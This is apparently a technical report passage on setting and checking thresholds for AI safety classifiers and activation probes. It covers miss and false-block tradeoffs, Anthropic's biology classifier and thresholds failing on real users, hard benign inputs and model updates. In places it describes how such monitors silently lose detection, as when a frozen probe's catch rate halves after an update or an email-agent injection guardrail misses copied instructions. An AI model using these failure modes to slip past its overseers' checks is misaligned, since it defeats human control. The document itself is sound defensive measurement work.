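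An operator can get such a reduction in three ways, which affect misses very differently. One is to raise the threshold, which moves the detector along its existing ROC curve and lets more attacks through. Suppose the weaker detector in the table starts at the 1% miss ceiling, where it blocks 63% of benign inputs. Cutting those blocks by 85% through the threshold alone would raise its miss rate to about 25%.

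Retraining can improve the tradeoff between misses and benign blocks. If training raised the average attack score from 2 to about 3.6, the same detector could block 85% fewer benign inputs and still miss only 1% of attacks. That is a large improvement, though perhaps realistic for a classifier that initially flagged almost everything on its subject.

The operator can also change which requests it wants to block. Some correct blocks then become false positives, and the measured error rates can improve even if the detector's scores and threshold stay the same. Comparing the old and new rates means little unless both use the same definition of what should be blocked.

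Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for which content to allow, to spell out benign uses. It then generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. It mentions no new numerical threshold, though its diagram shows the boundary moving toward the harmful side, a shift that new rules, retraining or a new threshold could each produce. Anthropic already regarded questions about symptoms and lab results as harmless at launch, so the new rules seem to have changed what it told the classifier to block more than what it considered dangerous.

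The change in definition is clearer in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announces 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to letting the new model find software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. Fable 5's classifiers were designed to block searches for vulnerabilities that other models couldn't find, so not all of the 60% drop reflects better detection.

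Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the rate changed. Anthropic could settle this by running both classifiers on the same fresh set of attacks and publishing the results under one definition of harm.

### Researchers, clinicians and the cost of the margin

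The case for limiting misses first depends on benign blocks doing little harm, and biologists have good reason to dispute this. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist argues that applying Fable 5's launch safeguards to every new model would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and warns that harsh regulation could slow the search for new treatments. The objection is stronger because Anthropic itself reported at launch that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. If that speedup is close to typical, keeping the model from a drug researcher could delay treatments by years, and an operator would have to weigh that harm against the attacks that blocking prevents.

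Anthropic replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The first argument is strong for requests close to weapons work. The second justifies a temporary margin, and it was most convincing for students and clinicians, who got much of their access back in August. But professional researchers are still waiting, and Fable 5 still falls back for requests in much of virology, toxicology and molecular design.

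Those blocks don't appear in the false-positive figures either, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use research. When a vaccine developer gets a fallback, the classifier has worked as designed. Anthropic can therefore say that biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates in September, and charge users for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. That makes sense as a way to discourage repeated attempts, but legitimate virologists also have to pay it.

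Anthropic's longer-term answer is to verify users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations access to its most capable models for internal research, and a separate program with the US government covers the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Verification is a sensible way to reduce the burden because attacks should be rarer among vetted users, so a given detector score is less likely to indicate one. It is less helpful to researchers who don't belong to a qualifying organization. Affiliation is also imperfect evidence of good intent, since the user behind the chikungunya request had ties to a military research institute.

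## Which benign inputs the limit should cover

The average rate at which Claude Fable 5's safeguards fired was a poor guide to how often they fired on biology questions, and a 1% limit on blocked benign inputs can mislead in the same way. With the same detector and threshold, an operator can meet the limit on everyday instructions and still block a tenth of its own customers' requests.

### Moving a threshold to other inputs

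Let P be the benign population that supplied the calibration set, and let B be another benign population. Leaving sampling error aside, the threshold τ is the (1 − α) quantile of P's scores, the score that a share α of P exceeds. The realised block rate on B is

share of B with s(x) > τ.

The threshold transfers if this share stays within α. Only the upper tail of B's scores matters, so two populations with the same average score can have different block rates. Suppose scores in P follow the normal distribution N(0,1) and α is 1%, which puts the threshold at 2.326. The detector blocks 2.6% of B if B has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.2, and 3.4% if B has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.5.

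The relative error grows as the budget gets tighter. That half-unit shift turns a 5% block rate into 12.6%, two and a half times the budget, and a 0.1% block rate into 0.48%, nearly five times the budget.

A general bound on the change uses the total-variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* uses it to limit how far an AUROC can move when the labels change. Scoring above τ is an event too, so

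α − d ≤ realised block rate ≤ α + d.

For bell curves half a standard deviation apart, d is 0.197. With a 1% limit, the bound allows a block rate of up to 20.7%, although the true rate is 3.4%. If 3% of traffic came from a new kind of user with no counterpart in the calibration set, the bound would allow anything from 0% to 4%. The bound is loose because it covers every possible difference between the populations, including differences among low scores that never lead to a block. It also has little practical use, because an operator with enough inputs from B to estimate d to within a percentage point could count how many score above τ instead.

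*SpecGuard* (2026) describes the problem in a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector flags queries with unusually low agreement scores. Harmless structured tasks get high scores, while harmless summarization tasks get lower and more varied ones, so a threshold set on structured tasks could flag many harmless summaries. The detector still separated summaries with the trigger from those without it reasonably well (AUROC 0.874), but summaries needed their own threshold.

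### Curated instructions and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds transfer from curated prompts to the messages that people send to chatbots. They tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's representation, layer by layer, with those of benign and malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples.
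- HiddenDetect looks for refusal-related patterns in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe learns from 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts.

They added windowed perplexity, which measures how unusual stretches of the text are, as a baseline. They ran all five detectors with four open chat models, which gave 20 detector–model pairs.

For each pair, they used 200 prompts from Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions, to set a threshold with a nominal budget of 5%. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of real users' messages. The table gives the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector blocked.

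| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On both ToxicChat and WildChat, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs blocked more benign inputs than the limit allowed. The exception in both cases was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which caught only 3.7% of attacks.

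These tests used a 5% limit, and a stricter one would probably have transferred worse. If Dolly and ToxicChat scores followed bell curves of equal width, MTK's 23.6% block rate on Llama-2 would put the curves about 0.93 standard deviations apart. A 1% limit would then produce a block rate of about 8%, or eight times the limit, compared with nearly five times at 5%.

A threshold estimated from 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, so Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the excess. They calculated that if Dolly and the real users' prompts were interchangeable, a measured rate above about 9% would occur less than 5% of the time. In the table, 16 of the 20 rates are above 9%. Most of the pairs stayed above the bound even after a correction for multiple comparisons.

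They also recalibrated MTK on sets of ToxicChat prompts no larger than the Dolly set, and it blocked fewer prompts from real users than with the Dolly threshold. Because these sets were no larger, the difference must come from the kind of prompt. They report this check only for MTK, so for the other detectors the 9% bound is the only evidence that sample size doesn't explain the difference.

Dolly prompts got lower scores than real users' messages. For MTK and the probe, part of the reason may be that 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts also came from Dolly. The researchers kept those 300 prompts out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts would still resemble them. This resemblance can't explain the result for windowed perplexity, which uses no reference prompts. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so a few suspicious messages did not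 cause the excess on WildChat.

A threshold that blocks more benign inputs than the limit allows also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% across 12 families of jailbreaks. Recalibrating on ToxicChat lowered its benign block rate to 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell to 57% and it missed some families almost entirely. For GradSafe on Mistral, the same change cut detection from 75% to 35%. Readers of a published detection rate at "5% false positives" therefore need to know which benign prompts the researchers used.

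### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

People who build or defend AI systems often use the vocabulary of attacks in benign inputs. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 hard examples to test prompt-injection detectors. They took 872 from public collections of prompts, keeping those about subjects such as security and system prompts, and wrote the other 600 themselves. Two annotators, working blind, judged whether 200 of the inputs were benign and agreed on 199.

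The best of three detectors trained on other data, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on familiar test data and blocked 1.2% of the benign prompts there. At the same threshold of 0.5, it blocked 31% of the public hard benign inputs and 48% of the ones written for the benchmark.

Shire and Kim then searched for any threshold that would block at most 10% of the public hard benign inputs and keep F1 at 0.95 or above. They tried the full range from 0 to 1 on five trained copies of each detector. They found none, even with the advantage of using the test labels, which no real operator would have. The lowest block rates that met the F1 condition averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for a smaller model called DistilBERT and 24.1% for a classifier based on word frequencies.

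This result depends largely on the F1 condition. A looser search chose the threshold on the hard benign inputs themselves and required only that the detector catch half the attacks. DistilBERT could then meet the 10% target, and even a 5% target, while catching 79% of attacks. For DeBERTa, the paper contradicts itself by giving 15.5% as the lowest possible block rate but also describing the 10% target as just met. So with at least one detector, a high enough threshold protects hard benign inputs but misses about a fifth of the attacks.

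Raising the threshold slightly would achieve little. One copy of DeBERTa scored 32% of the hard benign inputs at 0.9 or more and 63% at 0.1 or less, with very few in between.

None of these rates estimates how often the detector would block ordinary users, because the inputs were chosen for their difficulty. If a share h of benign traffic resembled the public hard inputs and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, DeBERTa's overall block rate would be

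(1 − h) × 1.2% + h × 31%.

That is 1.5% when h is 1% and 4.2% when h is 10%. A general chatbot might be near the lower figure, and a tool for security teams could be well above the higher one.

Even among prompts filtered by subject, the block rate varied with the source. DeBERTa blocked 37% of the hard inputs from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, but 5% of those from Dolly. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 68 Dolly prompts and the training data included paraphrases of other Dolly prompts. But the gap is in the same direction as in the ToxicChat results, and it suggests that adding Dolly's security questions to a Dolly calibration set wouldn't make the set represent real users.

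Professional language can have a similar effect. The word-frequency classifier blocked none of 250 benign medical questions and 0.4% of 250 pieces of code, but 25% of 250 texts from European human rights cases. A law firm using this detector would therefore have many more benign inputs blocked than a hospital using the same threshold.

Training on hard examples written by hand didn't solve the problem either. After Shire and Kim added 419 of them to the training data, DeBERTa's block rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the inputs they had written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public inputs. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. An operator who tested the retrained detector only on questions the operator had written would wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed.

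### New templates and longer conversations

Block rates can change sharply even when users keep doing the same kinds of tasks. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao tested a guardrail for AI agents that handle email. The guardrail raises an alert when an agent's reply is too similar to the messages the agent retrieved, because the similarity may mean that an injected instruction is copying itself from agent to agent. But legitimate replies also copy text when a user asks for a quotation or wants to reuse a template.

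Xiao calibrated the threshold on 192 legitimate replies, split equally among acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and template reuse. His rule allowed up to three alerts, and none occurred. He then tested 192 new replies from each of two language models. These covered the same four tasks in the same proportions, but the requests were worded differently and the source messages had a different format. The guardrail flagged 15 (7.8%) of one model's replies and 69 (35.9%) of the other's.

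Chance is unlikely to explain the 35.9% rate. If the 192 replies were independent and their source hadn't changed, a threshold set to allow three alerts would have about a 5% chance of a true alert rate above 4%. The replies came from 24 request templates, so they weren't independent and the true margin is wider, but 35.9% is still far outside it. Xiao changed the requests and the formats together, so we can't tell from his results which mattered more. In an earlier test that reused the calibration templates, the threshold gave no false alerts.

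At the default threshold of 0.5, the guardrail caught 11 of 19 replies that passed on a working injection, but it caught only one at the transferred calibrated threshold.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, report an even larger failure. Their detectors score whole conversations to catch users who build up to a harmful request over several turns. They set each threshold to catch 90% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark, with no limit on blocked benign inputs. At these thresholds, one detector flagged 80% of about 1,000 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats, and another flagged all of them.

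The detector that flagged everything had a threshold of 0.476. Raising it to 0.492 eliminated the flags, so the harmless conversations' scores must all fall within that narrow range. However, Mishra and colleagues chose the higher threshold using the same ShareGPT conversations, so the zero isn't an independent test result. They also report that this detector caught 90% of the benchmark's attacks at 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, but raising a detector's threshold can't make it catch more attacks on the same test set. The 90% may be the target they set on other data, but the claim of perfect detection still needs checking.

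A simpler scoring formula from the same paper flagged all 120 harmless conversations in another test. Its threshold came from a dataset that counted many direct, single-message attacks as negatives only because they didn't build up over several turns. A threshold chosen to separate gradual attacks from sudden ones won't necessarily let harmless conversations through.

### How an average hides a heavily blocked group

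Even a threshold calibrated on exactly the right traffic can treat some users badly. Suppose 98% of benign inputs come from ordinary users, who have 0.2% of them blocked, and 2% come from security workers, who have 15% blocked. The overall rate is

0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 15% = 0.496%.

The operator is well under the 1% limit, but the security workers sent 60% of the benign messages that were blocked. If blocks were independent, a security worker who sent 20 benign messages would have a 96% chance of at least one block, compared with 4% for anyone else.

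The overall rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of benign traffic. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) write a classifier's error rate the same way in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*. The overall rate can therefore change when only the shares do. If security workers grew from 2% to 10% of benign traffic, the overall rate would rise to about 1.7% and exceed the budget, even though nobody's chance of being blocked had changed.

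An operator who wants to protect the smaller group can give each group its own budget and threshold, or find the threshold that the most heavily blocked group needs and use it for everyone. The table compares these policies with a single pooled budget, using a 0.5% budget for each policy. It assumes that ordinary users' benign scores follow N(0,1), security workers' benign scores follow N(1.84,1), and attack scores follow N(4,1) regardless of who sends the attacks. At a threshold of 2.88, these distributions give the rates above.

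| | One pooled budget | A budget for each group | Strictest group's threshold for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for ordinary users | 2.88 | 2.58 | 4.42 |
| Threshold for security workers | 2.88 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| Ordinary users' inputs blocked | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Security workers' inputs blocked | 15% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| All benign inputs blocked | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Attacks missed from ordinary accounts | 13% | 8% | 66% |
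| Attacks missed from security accounts | 13% | 66% | 66% |

Using the strictest group's threshold for everyone is simple, and the operator doesn't need to know who belongs to which group when an input arrives. But in this example it misses two thirds of all attacks in order to protect 2% of users, and it leaves nearly all of the budget unused.

Separate budgets can reduce the total number of missed attacks. A score of 2.88, the pooled threshold, is strong evidence of an attack when the input comes from an ordinary user, because that score is about 33 times as common among attacks as among ordinary users' benign inputs. For a security worker, the same score is slightly more common among benign inputs than among attacks. The operator therefore does better by blocking more of the ordinary users' inputs and fewer of the security workers'. If 2% of attacks came from security accounts, separate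 budgets would miss about 9% of attacks overall, compared with 13% for the pooled budget.

That advantage disappears if enough attackers join the protected group. Once more than about 9% of attacks come from security accounts, separate budgets miss more attacks than the pooled budget, and at worst they miss 66%. Attackers could easily join if all they had to do was tick a box saying "I work in security". Separate thresholds therefore need some form of verification, or groups that an attacker gains nothing by joining.

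Unlike a pooled budget, group budgets also protect the operator against a change in the mix of users. If every group's block rate is at most 0.5%, the overall rate will be too, whatever the mix of groups. Group budgets don't protect against a change within a group. Xiao's threshold failed even though his agents did the same four tasks in the same proportions.

The operator also needs enough data for each group. Guaranteeing a 0.5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 598 benign inputs per group. If a group makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample would need about 30,000 benign inputs to include 598 from that group. Dividing users by profession, language and product quickly creates groups with too few inputs to guarantee the limit.

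Fan and colleagues handle group differences differently. In their main example, a bank limits the share of defaulting borrowers it approves, then rejects as few good applicants as it can while keeping the rejection rates for good applicants in two groups within a chosen amount ε of each other. A safety detector built this way would limit misses and accept the resulting benign blocks as long as both groups were blocked at about the same rate. Fan and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold at once, but their method has to set two thresholds together. Requiring similar rates is also weaker than setting a limit on benign blocks, since an operator could meet the requirement by blocking 15% of everyone's harmless inputs.

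A service with a known group of heavily blocked users therefore has good reason to publish two limits, one for all benign traffic and one for that group. The group's limit could be looser, perhaps 2% instead of 0.5%. In the example, that would put the security workers' threshold at about 3.9 and cut the miss rate on their accounts from 66% to 46%.

### Calibrating on the traffic the detector will face

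*SpecGuard* recommends the most direct remedy, which is to set the threshold on the traffic that the detector will score. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on real users' prompts with a 1% limit, the 20 pairs blocked between 0.4% and 2.0% of a separate set of benign prompts. That set had about 500 prompts, so 1% is only about five prompts, and much of the spread could be chance. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly. An operator with no traffic of its own should therefore start with public logs of real conversations rather than curated instructions.

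A new product has no traffic before it launches, and traffic from an older product may not resemble what the new one will receive. The operator can let the detector score inputs for a few weeks before it blocks anything, as Anthropic did with its classifier in December 2025. The detector doesn't protect the product during those weeks, which may be unacceptable for a model with dangerous capabilities.

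Real traffic also has to be labeled as attacks or benign inputs, and the labels can be wrong. WildChat's benign labels, for example, were assigned automatically, so some of the blocks that Tehabsim and colleagues counted as false could have been correct. This is unlikely to explain false-block rates several times the limit, though.

Blocking can also change the traffic by driving users away. If half the security workers in the earlier example gave up and left, the overall benign block rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.35%. The operator might mistake that for an improvement. An operator who recalibrated to bring the rate back up to the 0.5% limit would lower the threshold and block the remaining security workers even more often. With a fixed sample of past inputs from each group, the operator can test a new threshold and see how often it would have blocked the people who left.

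### Reweighting an old calibration set

Sometimes an operator has plenty of labelled benign inputs from one source and only unlabelled inputs from the place where it will use the detector. Importance weighting makes the old set stand in for the new traffic by counting some inputs more than others. Each input x gets the weight

w(x) = how common x is among new benign inputs ÷ how common x is in the calibration population.

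The operator then picks the lowest threshold at which the inputs above it carry at most a share α of the total weight.

Suppose a calibration set of 10,000 benign prompts contains 50 security questions, or 0.5%, but security questions will make up 2% of benign prompts on the new service. To match that share, each security question gets a weight of 4, and every other prompt gets about 0.98. If 20 ordinary prompts and seven or eight security questions score above a threshold, the unweighted block rate is about 0.27%. The weighted rate is about 0.5%, which is the block rate the new service would have.

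Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built these weights into the conformal method, which ranks each new input among the calibration scores. In place of a plain count, the p-value becomes

p = (weight of calibration inputs scoring at least as high + w(x)) ÷ (weight of all calibration inputs + w(x)),

where x is the new input. If the weights are exactly right, flagging when p ≤ α keeps the benign block rate within the budget on average, just as the unweighted method does when the population hasn't changed.

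An operator has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its output into odds. Errors in the weights matter most for the rare inputs with large weights, which are often the high-scoring ones that determine the threshold. In the example, more than half of the estimated block rate comes from seven or eight prompts. Sampling chance could easily add or remove two or three of them, which would move the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points.

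Unlabelled traffic also contains attacks. If the classifier learns to match all new traffic instead of only the benign part, it will give too much weight to harmless prompts that look like attacks. The threshold is then too high, and the detector misses more attacks.

Weighting also can't supply kinds of input that are missing from the calibration set. If the set contains only single instructions, there are no long conversations to weight more heavily, and if it has no legal text, the operator can't use it to learn how a detector will treat a law firm's inputs. Weighting suits a change in the proportions of familiar inputs, but the operator needs new data for new formats like those in Xiao's test.

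### Measuring the block rate after launch

Once the detector is running, the operator can count how many inputs it flags. With π as the base rate,

flag rate = (1 − π) × benign block rate + π × detection rate.

A sudden rise in flags is hard to interpret, because either a wave of attacks or a new group of harmless users could cause it.

Reviewers can separate the two by reading a random sample of the flagged inputs. The service in the earlier examples gets one million inputs a day and flags 10,890. Suppose reviewers read 400 of those and judge 368 (92%) benign. That implies about 10,000 benign blocks among roughly 999,000 benign inputs, a rate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval from about 0.97% to 1.03%. The result barely depends on π, since the number of benign inputs would fall by only about 1% if attacks were ten times as common.

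Reading 400 benign inputs drawn from all traffic would be far less informative. About four would be above the threshold, and the 95% interval for the share above it would be roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. Reviewers would spend most of their time on inputs the detector had not come close to blocking.

The operator can also use the flagged sample to correct the threshold. To reduce the benign block rate from 1% to 0.5%, it can raise the threshold to the median score of the 368 benign inputs and count how many of the 32 attacks would then get through. To judge a lower threshold, it has to read unflagged inputs that score just below the current one.

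Reviewers will disagree about some inputs, particularly the dual-use questions that detectors most often flag. If they were unsure about 40 of the 400 inputs, the estimated benign block rate could change by about 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the sampling error. It helps to count the uncertain cases separately and report the rate with and without them.

A sample of all flags can still include too few from a small group to show that many of its benign inputs are blocked. If a group sent only 0.1% of benign inputs and had 15% of them blocked, it would account for about 150 of the day's 10,890 flags, and a random sample of 400 would include five or six of those. The operator would learn more by sampling each group's flags separately, estimating how many were on benign inputs, and dividing that number by the total benign inputs the group sent.

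## Whether a threshold survives a change of model

A threshold can fail when the operator replaces the language model that a probe reads, even if users keep sending the same requests. The same prompt produces different activations in the new model, so the probe gives it a different score. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the share of benign inputs above it can change as soon as the new model is in use.

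A text classifier that reads only the user's message gives it the same score whichever model answers, so its threshold still applies when the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, points out that such detectors are easier to reuse, while a probe is tied to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Operators accept this because probes take so little compute to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

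### Why AUROC can stay the same

The bell-curve detector from the earlier sections has attack scores averaging 2 and a threshold of 2.326 for a 1% budget. If a model update adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.92 because each attack that scored above a given benign input still does. But 3.4% of benign inputs now score above the threshold, and the detection rate rises from 37% to 57%. If the update subtracts 0.5 instead, the benign block rate falls to 0.24% and the detection rate to 20%. Any update that keeps the scores in the same order, including one that stretches them, leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change both rates at a fixed threshold.

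The largest test of probes under model updates mainly measured AUROC. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after 12 kinds of updates to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

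Duan also found that detection rates at a 1% benign block rate fell much further than AUROC. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 and the median detection rate fell by ten percentage points. The detection figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% limit allowed only one of them above the threshold. Neither figure measures the benign block rate when the old model's threshold is reused on the new model.

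### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured that rate directly. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model with 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set a threshold to flag at most 1% of a benign calibration set. They ran the same prompts through the new model with the probe and threshold unchanged. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained five copies of each probe and averaged the results over 1,000 ways of dividing the benign prompts between calibration and testing.

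The tests covered 16 public model updates, two of which were tested on two collections of prompts, making 18 cases. The benign block rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cases in the first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows eight of the 18 cases. A base model has only learned to predict text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow requests.

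| Update | Benign block rate multiplied by | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First phase* | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
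| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| *Second phase* | | | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction-trained version | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, both instruct | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

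In the first row, the average block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17.4 is an average of ratios, so it differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01. In the service from the earlier sections, this increase would raise benign blocks from about 10,000 a day to about 151,000. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cases.

Detection rose in all ten cases where the block rate doubled, as it would if somebody had lowered the threshold. In the last row, the benign block rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. This is more worrying because users wouldn't complain about fewer blocks, and the AUROC fell by only 0.004.

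Four of the ten doublings are uncertain, because their ranges across the 1,000 divisions included ratios below two. All the models were open and had at most nine billion parameters. Shire and Kim assumed that an operator would keep the old threshold after an update, but they did not show that any company does.

A looser limit reduced the relative change in the rate of blocked benign prompts, but often not the absolute change. With a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cases, compared with ten under the tighter limit. But for the Mistral base-to-instruct update, it was multiplied by about 5.2, so roughly a quarter of benign prompts were blocked.

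The change in block rate also depends on the layer the probe reads. Shire and Kim picked the layer of the old model where the probe ranked prompts best, as an operator might. At the worst layer in each first-phase case, the block rate rose by a factor of 3.3 to 54. Even Qwen2.5, which looks fairly stable in the table, had a layer where the rate more than tripled. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help much, since the rate still at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

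### Why the two phases can't be compared

The eight failures in the first phase and three in the second don't show that updates to instruct models are safer than turning a base model into an instruct model, because the phases differed in several ways. In the first phase, all the updates started from base models, and the probe read every token of the plain prompt. In the second, most started from instruct models, and the probe read only the user's message inside a chat template, the standard wrapper that marks who is speaking. The second phase also used only one collection of prompts and a calibration set five times as large.

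Three second-phase updates changed the template or its default text along with the model, including both updates that doubled the block rate. When Shire and Kim refitted the second-phase probes to read the last position of the templated input, neither update doubled it. The Llama instruct update raised the block rate to 2.3 times its old value with the original probe, but cut it to about half with the refitted one. The refitted probes could also use a different layer and settings, so the reading position may not be the only cause. Still, the same update can raise the block rate for one probe and not for another.

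Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the second-phase updates before they had any evaluation scores from those updates, but no written rule survives for the first phase. They also preregistered predictions about how well a simple model would account for the second-phase changes and how different checks would compare. They preregistered by making a dated entry in their own repository, which is weaker than filing with a public registry. They did not preregister the counts of doublings and halvings, and they chose the cutoffs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores. They report that 69 of their 107 recorded predictions held, and that 17 of those 69 were mathematical identities or checks on the procedure.

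### How the mean and spread explain the change

The simple model uses two numbers, or moments, from the benign scores, which are their mean and their standard deviation. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same figures afterwards. The model supposes that each benign prompt's score changes to

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ ÷ σ₀,

and then counts how many of these modelled scores are above the old threshold.

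For example, suppose the benign scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the update changes these to 0.5 and 1.2. A prompt that used to score 1.6 now scores 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42, which is above the threshold of 2.326. Every prompt that used to score above about 1.52 is now over the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the block rate becomes 6.4%, compared with 3.4% if only the mean had moved.

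In the second phase, Shire and Kim tested the model on 63 combinations of update and layer. Its estimate of the change in block rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them, which met their preregistered target of 80%. A version that shifted only the mean was that accurate in 73%.

Those percentages make both versions look more accurate than they are, because the block rate hardly moved in most of the 63 combinations. In the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close in 17 and the mean-only version in nine, so correcting for the average shift alone would often leave the block rate wrong. The model also needs the new scores of the prompts whose block rate it calculates, so it can explain a change only after the fact.

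Retraining the probe on the updated models raised its AUROC by a median of only 0.002. The updated models' activations therefore still separated harmful prompts from benign ones about as well as before, and most of the loss in performance came from scores moving past a fixed threshold.

The kind of training made a large difference in a smaller experiment. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Across the layers, the block rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 after the general training and about five to ten after the safety training. The safety training had its largest effect after only 25 steps. They ran each kind of training once, so another run might give different factors, but the result is reason enough to recheck a threshold even after a short safety update.

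### Checking a threshold without new labels

An operator who has kept its benign calibration prompts can run them through the new model and compare the scores. Shire and Kim's check, which they call the estimated-rate check, uses the mean and standard deviation again, this time with the bell-curve formula. If Z follows N(0,1), the estimated change in the block rate is

P(Z > (τ − μ₁) ÷ σ₁) ÷ P(Z > (τ − μ₀) ÷ σ₀).

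The check raises a flag when this ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. With a 1% budget and no change in spread, a rise of about 0.27 standard deviations in the mean benign score is enough to trigger it. The operator needs no harmful prompts to run the check, and the estimate is tested on different prompts from those used to make it.

The table compares this check with three others on 156 combinations of first-phase case and layer. On average, the block rate had at least doubled or halved in about 103 of them. The AUROC rule, based on Duan's criteria, raises a flag when the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The direct count compares the number of stored benign prompts above the threshold before and after the update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test tests for any difference between the old and new score distributions.

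| Check | Share of damaging changes flagged | Share of other changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The AUROC rule raised no false alarms because it flagged only two of the 156 combinations. It also requires labelled harmful prompts, so it takes more work to run than the checks that outperformed it.

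The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can instead be too sensitive. It measures the largest gap between the two distributions anywhere on the scale, so, like the total-variation distance, it picks up differences among low scores. With 1,000 scores on each side, the test detects a gap of about six percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces that gap but raises a 1% block rate only to about 1.5%.

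False alarms would matter more in routine use than in this experiment, where about two thirds of the changes were damaging. If only one change in ten were damaging, about half of the flags from the estimated-rate check would be correct, compared with about 19% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. An operator could accept either check, because a false alarm requires little more than a closer look at the stored prompts.

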